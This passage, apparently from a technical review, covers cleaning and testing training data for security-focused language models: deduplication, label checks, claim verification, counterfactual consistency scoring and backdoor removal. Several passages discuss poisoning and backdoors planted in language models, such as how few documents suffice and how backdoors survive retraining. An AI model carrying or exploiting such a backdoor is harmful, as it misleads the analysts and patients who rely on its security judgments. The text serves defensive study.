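Developers remove copies so that one claim doesn't count many times, as it did when ten reposts halved the probability of exploitation that a model estimated. A program that compares runs of words will find verbatim reposts but miss rewordings, such as "attackers are exploiting the flaw" and "criminals already use this bug", which have no words in common.

Another approach turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the vectors. This finds more rewordings, but "version 2.1 is affected" and "version 2.1 is not affected" can also have similar vectors, so the program might mistake a correction for a copy of the error and delete it. Two independent investigations of one attack will also look alike, and deleting one discards real evidence. It is safer to group similar passages, work out how many investigations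 they come from, and keep one passage per investigation. An attacker could still defeat this by writing fifty different accounts for fifty websites.

Meng and colleagues recommend that before merging two claims, a program decide whether they concern the same entity, an alias, or something related but different. They propose this for retrieved passages, but it would also suit a training corpus. The program would merge PlugX and Korplug, which are two names for one malware family, but keep two overlapping hacking groups separate. It should also check for negation, because it could otherwise treat "not attributed to Silk Typhoon" as evidence that Silk Typhoon was responsible. Keeping the original name and adding the alias beside it makes a wrong merge easier to undo.

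Comparing articles with structured records, such as the NVD's product lists, can catch wrong version numbers and misquoted severity scores. Automatically removing every article that differs from its NVD entry would discard too much, because a text can differ without being wrong. A person should therefore review outright contradictions, and the program shouldn't always favor the database, which also contains errors. For obscure products, there may be nothing to compare against, because NIST may never add these details to their records.

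To check for wrong labels, developers commonly divide the data into ten parts, train a model on nine and use it to predict the labels in the tenth, repeating this for each part. A person then reviews the labels that conflict with the model's most confident predictions. This can find scattered typing errors, because the model learns the right pattern from the other records. Consistent errors are harder to find. If all 100 of Alice's malicious alerts are labeled "benign", each round of training includes about 90 of them, and the model will probably predict "benign" for the other ten. The noise correction of Suciu and colleagues can handle consistent errors, but the developer must already know which group has them.

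### Programs that judge credibility

A developer can also score each report for credibility before adding it to the corpus. Khurana and colleagues' Reddit classifier accepted 26% of the posts that annotators had judged not credible and rejected 31% of the credible ones. In their labelled set, 253 of 1,206 posts (21%) weren't credible. Filtering that set with those error rates would reduce the non-credible share to about 9%, but would also discard nearly 300 credible posts.

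Mitra and colleagues calculate quality scores for individual entities and relationships in a knowledge graph, according to *CLIProv* (2025), a paper on finding attacks in computer logs. Arazzi and colleagues describe what appears to be Mitra's system. It extracts facts about malware from reports and attaches a web address, publisher, author, country, creation date and provenance score to each item. An analyst who gets a doubtful remedy from the graph can then see who proposed it. If the score mainly reflects the publisher's reputation, though, a famous company's mistake will score higher than an unknown researcher's correct warning.

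In *KGV*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) checked a report's claims against other reports. They collected 1,000 reports in sets of five, each set describing one hacking group. They checked one report in each set, using the other four as evidence. A language model extracted key points about who attacked, how and when, and broke them into separate claims. It then reduced each claim to a triple, such as "APT34, uses, phishing", and compared it with facts from a graph of the evidence reports.

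The system reached an F1 of 0.981 with the graph and 0.918 without it, while GPT-4 on its own reached 0.924. An earlier version that checked whole points without breaking them into claims made 112 errors, and the final version made 22.

A useful baseline for these scores is a program that accepts every point. Of the 864 points that the system checked, 653 were true, so this program would have an F1 of 0.86 if true points are the positive class. The error count supports that assumption, because the published precision and recall would then imply about 25 errors, compared with about 8 if false points were the positive class.

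The test was also easier for the system than real use would be. A language model wrote the false reports and the researchers edited them, so no attacker had tried to get past the checker. Every report came with four others about the same hackers, but a new attack may have no related reports.

Wu and colleagues' system treats a claim without matching evidence as unsupported, which is a serious weakness when it checks news. In one of their examples, it rejected the correct claim that CISA had issued an advisory about the hacking group BlackTech on 27 September 2023, because the date it retrieved belonged to something else.

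The evidence reports may have been unreliable too. Wu and colleagues describe all 800 as fully verified, but they count only 547 of the 1,000 reports as correct, including 117 of the 200 under test. If that count is right, 370 of the evidence reports were false.

*LRCTI* (2025), a later system from the same university, retrieves evidence in several steps and writes a justification for each verdict, so an analyst can check the reasoning. Either system could fail if an attacker also planted the supporting reports.

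### Why a coherent report can be false

Some checks test only whether the parts of a report or graph are consistent with each other. In *Coherence by Construction*, Fahim and Hossain (2026) prove a limit on such checks. They generate threat graphs by simulating attacks. A language model chooses the attacker's moves, and a separate program determines which ones succeed. An exploit has a 0.85 chance of working against a vulnerable service and 0.05 against a patched one. The program adds links only after a successful exploit or defensive action, so every link records an event in the simulation.

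Suppose a validator reduces a graph *G* to a set of features ψ(*G*), such as the number of links of each type, and calculates a score from them:

$$V(G)=f(\psi(G))$$

*V* uses only a graph's features, so if another generator produces incoherent graphs with the same distribution of features, the scores will have the same distribution too. No threshold can then separate the coherent graphs from the incoherent ones. For example, suppose someone randomly swaps the malware between the graphs of ten intrusions. A validator that only counts items and links would give the same total score, although the graphs would now link malware to flaws it never exploited.

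Fahim and Hossain compared their graphs with random ones and found that four standard tests didn't measure coherence. The random graphs scored better on a test of predicting missing links. Adding simulated graphs to real training data helped, but so did adding the same volume of random ones.

They didn't test false reports, and they warn that internal consistency differs from realism. But the same argument applies to truth as well as coherence. The gang targeting the hospital could write an advisory with a real product name, a plausible weakness type, a matching severity score and a false statement that version 4.2 fixes the flaw. A checker that relies only on features the gang can copy can't distinguish this advisory from a genuine one. It would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as the vendor's signature or the result of attacking version 4.2 in a laboratory.

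### Testing the trained model

Overall accuracy can hide a targeted fault because the target makes up so little of the test. If 20 of 10,000 test alerts name Alice, a model that gets those 20 wrong and everything else right is 99.8% accurate.

A confounded model can even have perfect overall figures. In the invented set of 1,000 vulnerabilities, a model that knew only how heavily people had reported each flaw forecast 13.7% for heavily reported flaws and 2.0% for the rest. Splitting its forecasts by product popularity gives these expected numbers:

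| Group | Flaws | Exploited, forecast | Exploited, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, heavily reported | 160 | 21.9 | 32 |
| Popular, little reported | 40 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Obscure, heavily reported | 80 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| Obscure, little reported | 720 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 48 | 48 |

The total is exactly right, even though every group's forecast is wrong. To find the errors, a developer has to suspect that they are related to popularity and have enough cases in each group to check. If the true error rate were 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing no errors in 30 cases.

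Splitting the data by source means training the model without one publisher's texts and then testing it on them. If it does much worse on those texts, it may have learned the other publishers' style. Splitting by date means training on older data and testing on newer data. This shows how well the model handles later attacks and removes some of the hindsight that makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. Neither split reveals a fault that all the data share, such as labels from sensors that miss the same attacks.

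To test for backdoors, Li and colleagues measure accuracy on clean inputs, the attack's success rate on inputs with the trigger, and how often the attacker's chosen output appears without the trigger. For classification, they calculate the success rate only on inputs the model got right before they added the trigger. This rule would have helped with the 100 mislabelled alerts. A model that calls everything benign gets no malicious alerts right, so testers would have had no cases to count and could not have reported a perfect backdoor. However, the tester has to know or guess the trigger.

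Comparing a model with its base model can help locate a fault. Suppose Llama's forecast changes by 2 percentage points when a tester replaces the mail server's name with the billing software's, while a security-specialised version's forecast changes by 40. The extra training probably caused the difference, but part of it may be true knowledge about which products attackers prefer. The comparison doesn't help locate the fault if both models give the same wrong answer. Training two copies of the base model, one with the suspect records and one without, would provide better evidence.

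When a test does find a fault, the developer will want to know which documents caused it. The exact method is to retrain the model without a document and see how the answer changes, but repeating this for every document would cost far too much. A cheaper estimate uses gradients, which show how the loss changes as each weight changes. One simple training step of size η on document *z* changes the loss on answer *a* by about

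$$\Delta L(a)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L(a)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* made the answer more likely. The developer can rank the documents by this similarity and read those at the top. This should work best when a few documents caused the fault, as might happen with obscure billing software. A wrong answer about the mail server may come from thousands of articles, and deleting the top ten would change little. The ranking also measures only influence, not truth, so a correct answer has influential documents too. A hospital that downloads a model without its training data can't use this method.

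### The counterfactual consistency check

A team can also test individual answers while the model is in use. Meng and colleagues propose changing details of a report that shouldn't affect the conclusion and checking whether the answer changes. They treat the attacker's techniques, the exploit's mechanism and the malware's behaviour as causal. Dates, the victim's sector and region, and traces of who published the report count as incidental. A program makes several copies of the report, edits only the incidental details, and calculates

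$$\Omega(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k=1}^{|\mathcal K|}\mathbf 1\!\left(\arg\max_{y'}P(y'\mid I_k(x))=y\right)$$

where *x* is the original report, *y* is the model's answer and *I*ₖ(*x*) is the *k*th edited copy. The term inside the sum is 1 if the model's most likely answer for that copy is still *y*, and 0 otherwise, so Ω is the share of edits that leave the answer unchanged.

Suppose a model reads about the billing flaw and predicts that attackers will exploit it. The program makes five copies of the text, two with new dates and one each with a new sector, region and publisher. If the model makes the same prediction for three of the copies, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. This is below the chosen threshold of 0.8, so the program flags the prediction as unreliable.

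The method can also replace the answer with a weighted consensus:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_k w_k\,P(y\mid x'_k)$$

Here *x*′ₖ is an edited copy, and its weight *w*ₖ is lower if the model is uncertain about it. Suppose the model gives exploitation a probability of 80% on three copies and 10% on the other two. The plain average is 52%, so the prediction is still exploitation. One possible weight is 1 minus the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) in bits. With these weights, the average falls to 41% and the prediction changes to no exploitation. This method gives more weight to copies on which the model is confident, but a model that has learned a false cue can be confidently wrong.

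Meng and colleagues report that all 15 models they tested improved on all 28 tasks. On predicting whether attackers will exploit a flaw, the AUC rose by 0.015 to 0.045. Foundation-Sec gained the most, going from 0.519 to 0.564, but was still close to chance. GPT-5 went from 0.821 to 0.836. Meng and colleagues attribute the specialised models' smaller gains to higher starting scores, but on this task those models started lower, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.77 for the general models.

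These gains are relative to standard inference on the original input. Averaging several answers often improves predictions by itself, so some of the gain may be unrelated to dates or sectors. A control that averaged answers over harmlessly reworded copies of the input would show how much.

The check's central assumption is doubtful for forecasts. Whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days depends on the date. A good model would classify Zerologon as under attack if the report was dated 24 September 2020, but not if it was dated 11 August. If two of five edits moved the September report to August, this model would score 0.6 and the program would flag its correct answer, while a model that ignored dates would score 1. Sector and region can matter too, since some gangs prefer hospitals and some attackers choose victims by country.

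Dates can matter even for attribution, where it seems safer to assume they don't. If the evidence is an IP address that a gang rented only in March, changing the report's date to June should make a model less sure that the gang was responsible. If the model switched its answer to "unknown", Meng and colleagues would class that as a contradictory-knowledge failure.

Their other recommendations also conflict with the assumption. The model is supposed to lower its confidence or abstain if a new date, sector or region would change its conclusion, prefer newer evidence, and explain how the risk depends on sector and region. A team that uses the check should therefore choose the edits separately for each question. The date matters for a 30-day forecast, for instance, but not for the weakness type of a piece of code.

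A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. If it has learned that attackers ignore little-known products, it may call the billing flaw safe in all five copies and score 1, because none of the edits changes the product's name. The same would happen with a backdoor whose trigger stays in every copy. A high score means only that the answer doesn't depend on the details the program changed.

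### Changing the evidence and the instructions

For each kind of failure, Meng and colleagues also propose one change to retrieval and one to the model's instructions. When an IP address has been reused, the retrieval program records how many campaigns the address has appeared in and ranks it lower if there are many. The model must then decide whether the address distinguishes one attacker from others before naming anyone. When reports conflict, the program groups passages that agree, and the model must state which source makes each claim before choosing a side or abstaining.

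The table shows how often four kinds of failure still occurred in specialised models after these changes.

| Failure | Retrieval changes only | Instruction changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding factors | 13.45% | 7.85% | 4.56% |
| Outdated evidence | 2.15% | 6.89% | 1.55% |
| Conflicting reports | 5.12% | 10.45% | 3.45% |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 24.12% | 14.56% | 11.25% |

Changing retrieval worked better than changing instructions for outdated and conflicting evidence, where the model needs better documents. Changing instructions worked better for confounding, where the model may already have the right documents but rely on the wrong details. Unfamiliar attacks remained a problem even with both changes.

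Several of the remedies tell the model to abstain when the evidence is weak. This can reduce failures simply because the model answers fewer questions, so a team should measure how many it still answers. The remedies also do not change the model's weights, so the original faults will return if another team uses the model without the retrieval program and instructions.

### What clean retraining removes

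Further training on clean data almost eliminated one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted but only slowly weakened another. Li and colleagues report that precise backdoors often survive both fine-tuning and preference tuning. One likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the loss never penalises the model's response to it.

If the developer knows the trigger, they can counter the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. Li and colleagues' SANDE method extends this to unknown triggers. It searches for an artificial input that produces the same bad output as the real trigger, then trains the model to answer normally when that input is present. In tests, it greatly reduced a backdoor that conventional safety training had failed to remove. But SANDE requires access to the weights and some knowledge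 of the bad output, and it handles only one trigger. An attack on an alert classifier would be hard to remove this way because the bad output is the word "benign", which the model also often uses correctly.

Another method, Antidote, zeroes the weights that contribute most to harmful responses. It finds them using pairs of harmful prompts and answers, so it suits a model that has started helping with dangerous requests. But a false statement that version 4.2 is safe looks like any other sentence about software, and Antidote would probably need examples of that particular falsehood to find the weights behind it.

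Some defences can make a model more vulnerable to attacks they weren't designed for. Li and colleagues applied three defences to small models, then planted a backdoor by editing the weights directly. In a film review classification task, the attack on Llama-3.2-1B succeeded 20.7% of the time without a defence. Vaccine raised the success rate to 40.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.7% to 49.3%, while RepNoise reduced the success rate to 4.5%. All three defences were meant to protect models against harmful fine-tuning, so this was an unusually hard test. The results still show why a developer should measure both the fault and the model's normal performance before and after any repair.

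Davidson and colleagues found that retraining a model on corrected facts can leave part of the old belief in place. Developers should therefore test both whether the model gives the new answer and whether it still accepts the old one.

The most thorough option is to discard the specialised model and retrain from its base model on a cleaned corpus. This removes the influence of every document the developer found and deleted, but any faults in the base model remain, as do any planted documents the cleaning missed. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and a filter caught 90% of them, 250 would be left, and Souly and colleagues found that number was enough to create a backdoor in their experiments.

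Cleaning doesn't remove confounding either, because a confounded corpus may contain no false records. A model forecasting from reporting alone would keep making the same errors on the invented set of 1,000 vulnerabilities until the developer added information about which products are popular.
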